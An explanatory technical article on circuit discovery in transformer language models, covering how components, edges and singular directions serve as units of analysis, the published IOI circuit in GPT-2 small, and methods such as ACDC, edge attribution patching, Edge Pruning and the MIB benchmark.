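# Units of Analysis in Circuit Discovery: Components, Edges and Weight Directions

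## What is a circuit, and what can count as one of its parts?

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick one behaviour of a network, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, which is a small set of the network's parts and connections that reproduces the behaviour on its own. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it still uses GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, so researchers can run it thousands of times on a single graphics card, disabling a different part each time.

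The definition leaves open what counts as a part. A part may be a block of several million weights or one direction inside one matrix, and the resulting circuit depends on this choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a good share of the model's performance, and notes that the result varies with how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

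### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, the logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. It starts as an embedding of the token and its position. In each of 12 successive layers, 12 attention heads compute vectors from the current stream and add them to it, and then an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) does the same. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

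A whole attention head or a whole MLP block is a component. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the arrangement as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the embedding, $f_i$ is the function that component $i$ computes, and $y_j$ is what an earlier component $j$ added to the stream. Because the input is a plain sum, the output of every earlier component arrives as a term of its own, even from ten layers back. So one can draw the model as a graph, with a node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. (A normalisation step rescales the sum before each component reads it, so the terms are not quite independent of one another.)

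Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. If we leave out the bias terms, two matrices describe a head. Let $x_d$ be the stream at the destination, the position where the head writes, and $x_s$ the stream at a source position, which cannot come later in the text. Then

$$A_{ds} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_d^\top W_{QK}\,x_s}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_d = \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds}\,W_{OV}\,x_s$$

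The QK matrix determines where the head attends. It scores each pair of positions, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The OV matrix determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Both matrices are 768 by 768, but each is the product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 64, so a head reads and writes far fewer directions than the residual stream has. An earlier component can influence a head through the query (the destination's side of the score), the key (the source's side) or the value (the content the head copies).

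An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by an output matrix to get a vector with 768 dimensions again. Each of the 3,072 hidden activations is a neuron.

### Ablation and activation patching

The standard test case in this field is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next token is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads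 carry out something like this procedure.

The basic experiment is ablation, which means removing or replacing a unit's contribution and observing the effect on the output. The crudest version sets the contribution to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the unit's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and instead used the unit's mean over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This mean preserves the information that a name appears in a given position but erases which name it is. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer to insert the unit's value from one other prompt, because both zeros and means can put the model in states that no real text produces.

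Activation patching replaces a unit's value with its value from another prompt. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it, the method takes three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupt run uses an altered prompt that lacks the information the task needs, for instance with the names changed. The patched run repeats one of these with one unit's value taken from the other, and everything after that unit recomputes as usual. Noising puts a corrupt value into the clean run to test whether the unit is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupt run to test whether the unit is enough to restore the behaviour.

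Noising and denoising can give different results, usually because of redundancy. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer alone. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer, so both heads appear to do nothing when tested one at a time. Denoising either head restores the answer. If the model instead needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does little to restore it.

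Researchers can also patch a connection between components. When Bhaskar and colleagues remove the edge from component $j$ to component $i$, they replace $y_j$ with its corrupt version only in the input to $i$. Every other component that takes input from $j$ still receives the clean value. Wang and colleagues use a related technique, path patching, to trace influence backwards from the logits. They change what one head sends along the direct routes to chosen receivers and hold all other heads fixed.

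### The published circuit, and how well it reproduces the model

Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads and grouped them into seven classes. In the usual notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
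| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name-movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
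| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Make up for the name-movers when someone ablates those |

("S" stands for the subject, here John.) The evidence for the individual roles is fairly direct. To test the name-mover heads, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the head's OV matrix and checked which tokens scored highest. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

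Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name-movers at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before compensated for the loss. They suspect that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this. A search that ablates one head at a time in an intact model would miss most of these eight heads.

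To evaluate a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's output. One of the two common measures is logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which equals $\log P(\text{Mary}) - \log P(\text{John})$. The full model averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The 26-head circuit falls short of the full model's average by 0.46, so it keeps 87% of the score.

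Logit difference ignores every token except the two names. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, yet it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its plain accuracy on the task at 79.7%. KL divergence, the other measure, takes in the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

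Here $p$ is the full model's distribution over next tokens $t$, and $q$ is the circuit's. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For example, a model might give Mary 0.50 and John 0.02, while a circuit gives them 0.25 and 0.01 and spreads the rest over other words in the same proportions as the model. The logit difference is the same for both, so the circuit is perfect by that measure, but the KL divergence is about 0.15. It would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the model were certain of one name and the circuit gave each name 0.5.

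A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit that omits the backup and negative heads, among others. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, closer than that of the full 26-head circuit. But when they ablated whole classes of heads in both the model and the simpler circuit, the model's performance dropped much less. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, in which an algorithm chose the heads to ablate. The gap between circuit and model then reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

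The circuit also consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating any one block other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. The count of 26 heads therefore depends on the choice to exclude MLP blocks and to treat each head as a single unit. Treating heads as single units suits the S-inhibition heads poorly, because their output carries two signals that a list of heads can't record separately, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that altered one signal or the other, and could fit the resulting logit difference as roughly $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where $S_{pos}$ is 1 for an intact position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ does the same for the name signal,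 with 0 for a random name.

### Rank-1 matrices and singular value decomposition

One can divide a head further by splitting its matrices. The smallest piece of a matrix is a rank-1 matrix, which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. If it reads along $v$ and writes along $u$, it turns an input $x$ into $(v \cdot x)\,u$, so the part of $x$ at right angles to $v$ has no effect on the output.

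Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits any matrix into a sum of such pieces:

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The reading directions $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions $u_k$. All have length 1. The singular values $\sigma_k$, never negative and sorted from large to small, give the strength of each piece. A 2-by-2 example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

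The left-hand piece reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 3), with singular value $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$. The right-hand piece reads along (1, −1) and writes along (3, −1), with singular value $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. Only the left-hand piece responds to the input (1, 1), giving (3, 9), and only the right-hand piece responds to (1, −1), giving (3, −1). The sum of these inputs is (2, 0), which the matrix maps to the sum of their outputs, (6, 8).

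There are other ways to split the same matrix into rank-1 pieces. Splitting it by columns gives one piece that reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 4) and another that reads (0, 1) and writes (0, 5). These also add up to the original matrix, but their writing directions are not at right angles. When the singular values all differ, SVD is the only split whose reading directions and writing directions are both at right angles to each other, which makes it a convenient default. This doesn't show that training arranged the model's computation along the SVD directions.

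In GPT-2 small, an attention head's QK and OV matrices each split into at most 64 pieces with nonzero singular values. Each piece is a singular direction of the head.

### Two separate choices

Conmy and colleagues describe the usual workflow in three steps: choose a behaviour and a measure, decide on the level of detail, then patch until only the necessary parts remain. The second step involves two decisions that are easy to mistake for one.

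Circuits can differ in the size of their units. A unit can be a component, a neuron, a feature or a direction in a weight matrix. A feature here is a direction in activation space that a separate small network has learned, and it is usually active on few inputs. That network is either a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a few such directions, or a transcoder, which learns to approximate the output of an MLP block, also from a few such directions.

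The other decision is whether to select units or the connections between them. Selecting edges does not divide a head into smaller parts. If a circuit includes the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to name-mover head 9.9, that edge carries everything 8.6 writes, including both the position signal and the name signal. One can also keep a single direction of head 8.6 without recording which later component uses it.

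Three methods differ in what they select. ACDC, the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, keeps components whole and selects connections, deleting each edge whose removal barely changes the output. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) selects much smaller units, singular directions, by training a mask of numbers from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each direction to keep. ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), selects connections between whole components and labels each connection with the singular directions it acts through in the receiving head's QK matrix.

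Whether a circuit is defined by its units or its connections can greatly change its measured accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models. They scored the same circuits twice, once keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected and once keeping every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge starts. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim that a circuit "works" therefore means little unless the reader knows which edges the test kept.

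### How the search space grows

The table gives the number of candidates in GPT-2 small for each combination.

| Size of the unit | Units | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Component | 156 | 10,296 to about 32,000, depending on the count |
| Neuron | 36,864 | about 623 million between MLP blocks |
| Feature | depends on the learned dictionary | depends on the learned dictionary |
| Singular direction | 36,864 | 658,944 pairs of an edge and a direction |

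The 156 components are 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. The number of edges between them depends on which destinations are counted. Franco and colleagues get 10,296 by counting only edges that end at an attention head, where each head can receive from the 13 components of every earlier layer. They leave out edges into MLP blocks because ACC++ explains attention and does not trace what drives an MLP block. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 (the exact sum under their rules is 32,491), because they give each head separate query, key and value inputs and also include the embedding, the MLP blocks' inputs and the final output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also separates the three inputs but considers only edges from head to head, which gives 28,512. So 1% of the edges in the same model can be about 100 edges or more than 300, depending on the counting rules.

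There are 36,864 neurons (12 × 3,072). There are also 36,864 singular directions, leaving out biases and counting 64 for each QK and each OV matrix and 768 for each of the two matrices in an MLP block. Franco and colleagues' 658,944 pairs are their 10,296 edges times the 64 directions of the receiving head's QK matrix. All these figures ignore token position. Wang and colleagues counted a head at each position as a separate node, and their 26 heads made up 1.1% of those nodes.

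Larger models have far more edges, since the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.87 million in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with about a hundred times the parameters of GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subset of the candidate components or edges. Even 156 components have about $9 \times 10^{46}$ subsets, and for Conmy and colleagues' edges the number of subsets has nearly 9,800 digits. Nobody can test them all, so every method takes a shortcut, and two methods that start from the same graph can return different circuits.

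## How do methods that treat heads and MLP blocks as whole units find circuits?

A model with two components has few enough edges to check by hand. Suppose the embedding carries the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupt prompt. Component A doubles its input. Component B comes after A, so it receives the embedding plus A's output. B's output is 0 for inputs up to 1, rises linearly for inputs between 1 and 2, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. The logit difference equals B's output. On the clean prompt, A outputs 2, B receives 1 + 2 = 3, and the logit difference is 1. On the corrupt prompt, every value is 0.

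The graph has six edges: three from the embedding (to A, to B and to the output), two from A (to B and to the output) and one from B to the output. Two possible circuits contain both components. An edge outside the circuit carries its corrupt value, 0.

| Circuit | Edges kept | Input to B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | embedding→A, A→B, B→output | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| Side by side | embedding→A, embedding→B, A→output, B→output | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 |

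The chain and the side-by-side circuit have the same nodes, but the chain reproduces the model exactly while the side-by-side circuit fails completely. A researcher who knew only that A and B matter could not tell whether B uses A's output or only the embedding.

Real circuits also look more alike as lists of nodes than as lists of edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using the smallest circuit they had found for each task that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, but edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. Part of this gap arises because two circuits can share an edge only if they share both of its ends. Edge overlap was no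 better than node overlap at predicting whether one task's circuit would work on another task (correlations of 0.83 and 0.86). The main reason to use edges is therefore that they describe the computation more specifically, rather than that they make circuits easier to compare.

### Path patching

Path patching measures what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver. The version that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit works roughly as follows.

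1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupt prompt, and record the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupt value. Hold every other head at its clean value, let the MLP blocks recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver only, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

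In the two-component model, with A as the sender and B as the receiver, step 2 gives B an input of 1 + 0 = 1. B then outputs 0 in step 3, and the logit difference drops from 1 to 0. Corrupting A's whole output would have the same effect here, but in a larger model it would also change the input to every other component that reads from A.

Wang and colleagues began with the logits as the receiver and found the name-mover heads. They then made the name-movers' queries the receiver, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards in this way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with extending the method to any number of paths in any computational graph. A person must still choose the receivers and decide which effects are large enough to follow up.

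### ACDC

ACDC automates the backward search. It starts with the full graph and visits the components in order from the output to the input. At each one, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the corrupt one, and computes the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of what remains. It deletes the edge permanently if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

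where $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the current circuit, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same circuit without the edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets.

In the earlier two-component model, with the change in logit difference standing in for KL divergence, ACDC keeps B→output because cutting it lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. It deletes the other two edges into the output, which have no effect. At B, it keeps A→B and deletes embedding→B. It then keeps embedding→A, since B now has no other source, and the resulting circuit is the chain embedding→A→B→output.

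ACDC tests each edge in the already pruned graph, so earlier cuts affect later decisions. This helps when one edge matters only in the absence of another, but it makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads could activate an MLP block on its own. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, because the second could still activate the block, and then had to keep the second. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so many small losses can add up to a large one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated ACDC runs on the same task can return different circuits that work about equally well.

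The best-known result from 2023 is for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small is given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should complete the year with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which an earlier manual study had identified.

ACDC's success on IOI depended on the threshold. At $\tau = 0.0575$ it found nine heads, all from the published 26, but no previous-token heads or negative name-movers. At $\tau = 0.00398$ it found both classes in a circuit of 443 edges, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative name-movers. These heads lower the right answer's logit, so removing them improves the logit difference, and ACDC therefore leaves them out of the circuit.

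Conmy and colleagues also adapted two older methods that select nodes: head importance scoring, which ranks units by a gradient, and subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over them. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a method separates the published circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect separation. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87, subnetwork probing 0.82 and head importance scoring 0.79. However, ACDC did not reliably beat the other two. On two small models compiled from known programs, it did badly when the removed edges carried corrupt values, but recovered both programs perfectly when those edges carried zeros.

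### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the same tasks. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v M$$

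Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupt prompts. $M$ is the performance measure, such as logit difference, and $\nabla_v M$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$, taken on the clean prompt. The gradient measures how sensitive $M$ is to small changes in that input, and the bracket is the change that corrupting the edge would make to it. Their product estimates the resulting change in $M$.

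EAP computes all the differences in output with one forward pass on each prompt, and all the gradients with one backward pass. It then scores each edge with just a dot product between two stored vectors, ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores, and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants.

The estimate assumes that $M$ changes linearly between the two values, but in the two-component model it doesn't. On the clean prompt, B receives 3, where its response is flat, so the gradient is 0. EAP therefore gives A→B a score of 0, even though cutting that edge destroys the behaviour.

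Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the two matched weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A ranking can put most of the right edges near the top even when its individual scores are inaccurate. Syed and colleagues recommended running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept, which improved the result further.

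EAP also can't use KL divergence as its measure, because KL divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so its gradient there is 0 for every edge.

### EAP-IG and relevance patching

Hanna and colleagues dealt with flat gradients by borrowing integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the corrupt and clean inputs and averages the results:

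$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Without a subscript, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupt prompts. The method runs the model on blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ steps were enough.

With five steps, the two-component model's embedding takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and B receives 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Two of these five inputs lie on the slope between 1 and 2, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is 0.4. This gives:

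| Edge | Real effect of corrupting it | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| embedding→B | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

EAP-IG now ranks A→B first, but it still gives embedding→B an unwarranted score because the blended prompts change both inputs at once.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, corrupting every edge outside the circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods did better partly because they gave a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, which the model can't do without. On IOI, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 80%. Across the six tasks, EAP-IG was better than EAP mainly at picking out the few dozen most important edges, which may explain why it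 works. Its scores were not consistently closer to the real effects than EAP's, and it was no better at ranking the edges as a whole.

A variant, EAP-IG-activations, blends the outputs of components instead of the embeddings. It takes more compute because the number of runs grows with the number of layers.

Relevance patching (RelP), a method from 2025, addresses the same weakness by replacing the gradient in EAP's formula with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes a score backwards from the output using a separate rule for each type of layer. Researchers choose the rules to avoid the distortions that nonlinear layers cause in plain gradients. RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

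### Edge Pruning

All the attribution methods score each edge as if the rest of the model were intact. Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, trains a mask over all the edges together. Each edge gets a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component $i$ computes

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} \big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

where $\tilde y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the corrupt prompt, and the sum includes the embedding. At $z_{ji} = 1$ the edge carries its clean value, and at 0 its corrupt value. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, to reduce the KL divergence from the full model while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The masks include random noise and a clipping step, which encourage them to settle at exactly 0 or 1. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 decides any that remain in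 between.

In the two-component model, suppose both masks on the edges into B are 0.5. B then receives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is on the slope. Raising the mask on A→B increases B's output twice as fast as raising the mask on embedding→B, so training has a usable signal. Once the A→B mask reaches 1, B's output is at its maximum even without the embedding, and the penalty can remove the embedding→B edge.

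This takes more memory because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of the shared residual stream, so the program has to store every earlier output separately.

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues reported circuits in GPT-2 small with less than half as many edges as those of rival methods at equal faithfulness. Their clearest example was IOI with 30 sentence templates, where a circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. They also timed the methods on a single H100 graphics card, with 96.6% of the edges removed:

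| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

For comparison, choosing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changed with more prompts because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps.

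Bhaskar and colleagues also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100s. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". When the prompt contained an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.87 million reached 79% accuracy, against 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87%, against 89%. The two circuits shared 653 edges. They interpreted only a small region of these circuits, and a thousand edges is still too many for a person to read easily.

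### Results on the MIB benchmark

These early comparisons used different tasks, measures and circuit sizes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test with four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ of a full model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component corrupted. Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. MIB turns these into two scores:

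- CPR is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size. Higher is better. It rewards circuits that perform the task well, and it can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges can beat the full model.
- CMD is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$. Lower is better. It rewards circuits that match the model, including the parts that hurt performance.

CPR and CMD require different circuits, but both can be built from the same list of edge scores. Choosing the edges with the highest signed scores favours CPR, while choosing those with the largest absolute scores includes the harmful edges and favours CMD.

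In November 2025, a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop added eight methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. One team combined existing methods. Their sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores, and their hybrid ensemble averages its result with three kinds of attribution. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but improved the selection of edges by resampling the prompts, dropping edges whose scores changed sign between samples, and choosing the circuit with an optimisation program instead of a greedy search. The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. The table gives results on IOI.

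| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | not given |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned edge mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | not given |
| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
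| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 |

In the original benchmark, EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both CPR and CMD. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the newer methods. Improved edge selection did best on CMD and the hybrid ensemble did best on CPR, but nobody ran the ensembles on the two larger models. Improved edge selection also failed badly once, with a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. Neither set of results includes RelP.

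Attribution approximates exact patching, so exact patching's result of 0.49 on Qwen is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran it on fewer prompts because it is so slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Exact patching did even worse on a model they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Its area under the ROC curve for separating the true edges from the others was 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for EAP-IG with blended activations.

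The low scores for nodes are partly due to how MIB counts size. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole nodes can't be very small. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, though, integrated gradients on nodes had a CPR of 1.87, the highest of any method, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

MIB's scores also depend little on how well small circuits perform. The area gives every size equal weight, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up about 1% of the score, and circuits with more than half the edges make up half. The random baseline is consistent with this, since a method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain half the edges, and then improve steadily to 1, gets a CMD of 0.75. A method can have a CMD close to 0 even if it does poorly on circuits with 1% or 2% of the edges, which are the ones most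 researchers want to read.

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found such a weakness in EAP-IG, which they had chosen for its MIB results. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a single circuit for the whole IOI task recovered about 65% of the model's performance, but circuits found separately for each prompt averaged below 50%. Astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, were much harder. In Llama-3.2-1B, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the total, before its circuits beat randomly chosen ones.

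Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the practice of scoring each edge alone. Averaging over many prompts reduces some of the noise, but this isn't possible with a single prompt. They noticed that circuits found from paraphrases of a question sometimes worked on the original when its own circuit failed, so they generated many candidate circuits and kept the best. This found small circuits that EAP-IG had missed, with 1.3% of the edges recovering about 60% of the model's performance on an average MMLU question.

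### Ranking units without corrupt prompts

Every method so far needs a corrupt version of each prompt, and the choice of corruption affects which circuit is found. For example, if the corrupt IOI prompt swaps in a random third name, the task becomes choosing Mary over that name. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced spectral circuit analysis, which ranks units without corrupt prompts. It takes the gradient with respect to the model's weights and relies on the idea that the gradients from paraphrases of a prompt should share a part that belongs to the task.

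1. For each of 100 examples, compute the gradient on five paraphrases and take the average. This cancels some of the variation due to wording.
2. Divide the weights into 24 groups, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. In each group, stack the 100 gradients into a matrix, apply SVD, and keep the leading directions that account for 95% of the total squared size.
3. Score each unit as the product of two numbers. One measures how closely the group's gradients agree in direction across examples. The other is the unit's share of the leading directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

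The units are the 144 heads, each represented by its value and output weights, and the two matrices of each MLP block. The method applies SVD to gradients, not to the weight matrices, and uses the resulting directions only to compute one score per unit, so it produces a ranked list of nodes. In the two-component model, it could at best show that A and B both matter, without distinguishing the chain from the side-by-side circuit.

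Zhang and colleagues compared the SVD-based ranking of heads with rankings from EAP and EAP-IG on twelve tasks, and found it about as good or better. On IOI, the top ten heads from both this method and EAP-IG were all among the 26 in the published circuit. Two simpler scores computed from the same gradients did clearly worse, which suggests that the SVD step matters. One score used the size of the gradients, and the other used how well their directions agreed.

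Zhang and colleagues describe their test inconsistently, in one place as restoring clean values in a corrupt run and in another as inserting corrupt values into a clean run. It is therefore unclear whether the results show that the top heads are enough for the behaviour or that they are necessary for it. The test also needs corrupt prompts, even though the ranking does not. The ranking still depends on the researcher's choice of measure, such as the logit difference between two names.

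### Why edge methods usually stop at components

GPT-2 small has 236 times as many neurons as components. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of units, so using neurons as the units multiplies it by about 236², or 56,000, from tens of thousands to about 623 million.

This causes a different problem for each method. In the timing test above, ACDC took about 0.6 seconds per edge, and at that rate 623 million edges would take more than 11 years. Edge Pruning would need 623 million masks, over five times the number of weights in GPT-2 small. EAP would still need only three passes through the model, but it would have to compute, average and rank 623 million scores, most of them close to zero and many of them noise.

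Finding circuits in larger models takes more computation, even when the units are whole components. Wu and Barez count 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B, so exact patching would take at least that many forward passes for every prompt. Mueller and colleagues could not run exact patching on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B. Methods that work with single neurons usually avoid this problem by selecting only the neurons and not the connections between them.

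## What goes unseen when one head does several jobs or several heads share one?

A subfunction is one of the distinct jobs that a component or group of components does. Subfunctions overlap when they share one component, and a subfunction is distributed when several components carry it out together. In either case, a search that treats heads as whole units can give misleading results.

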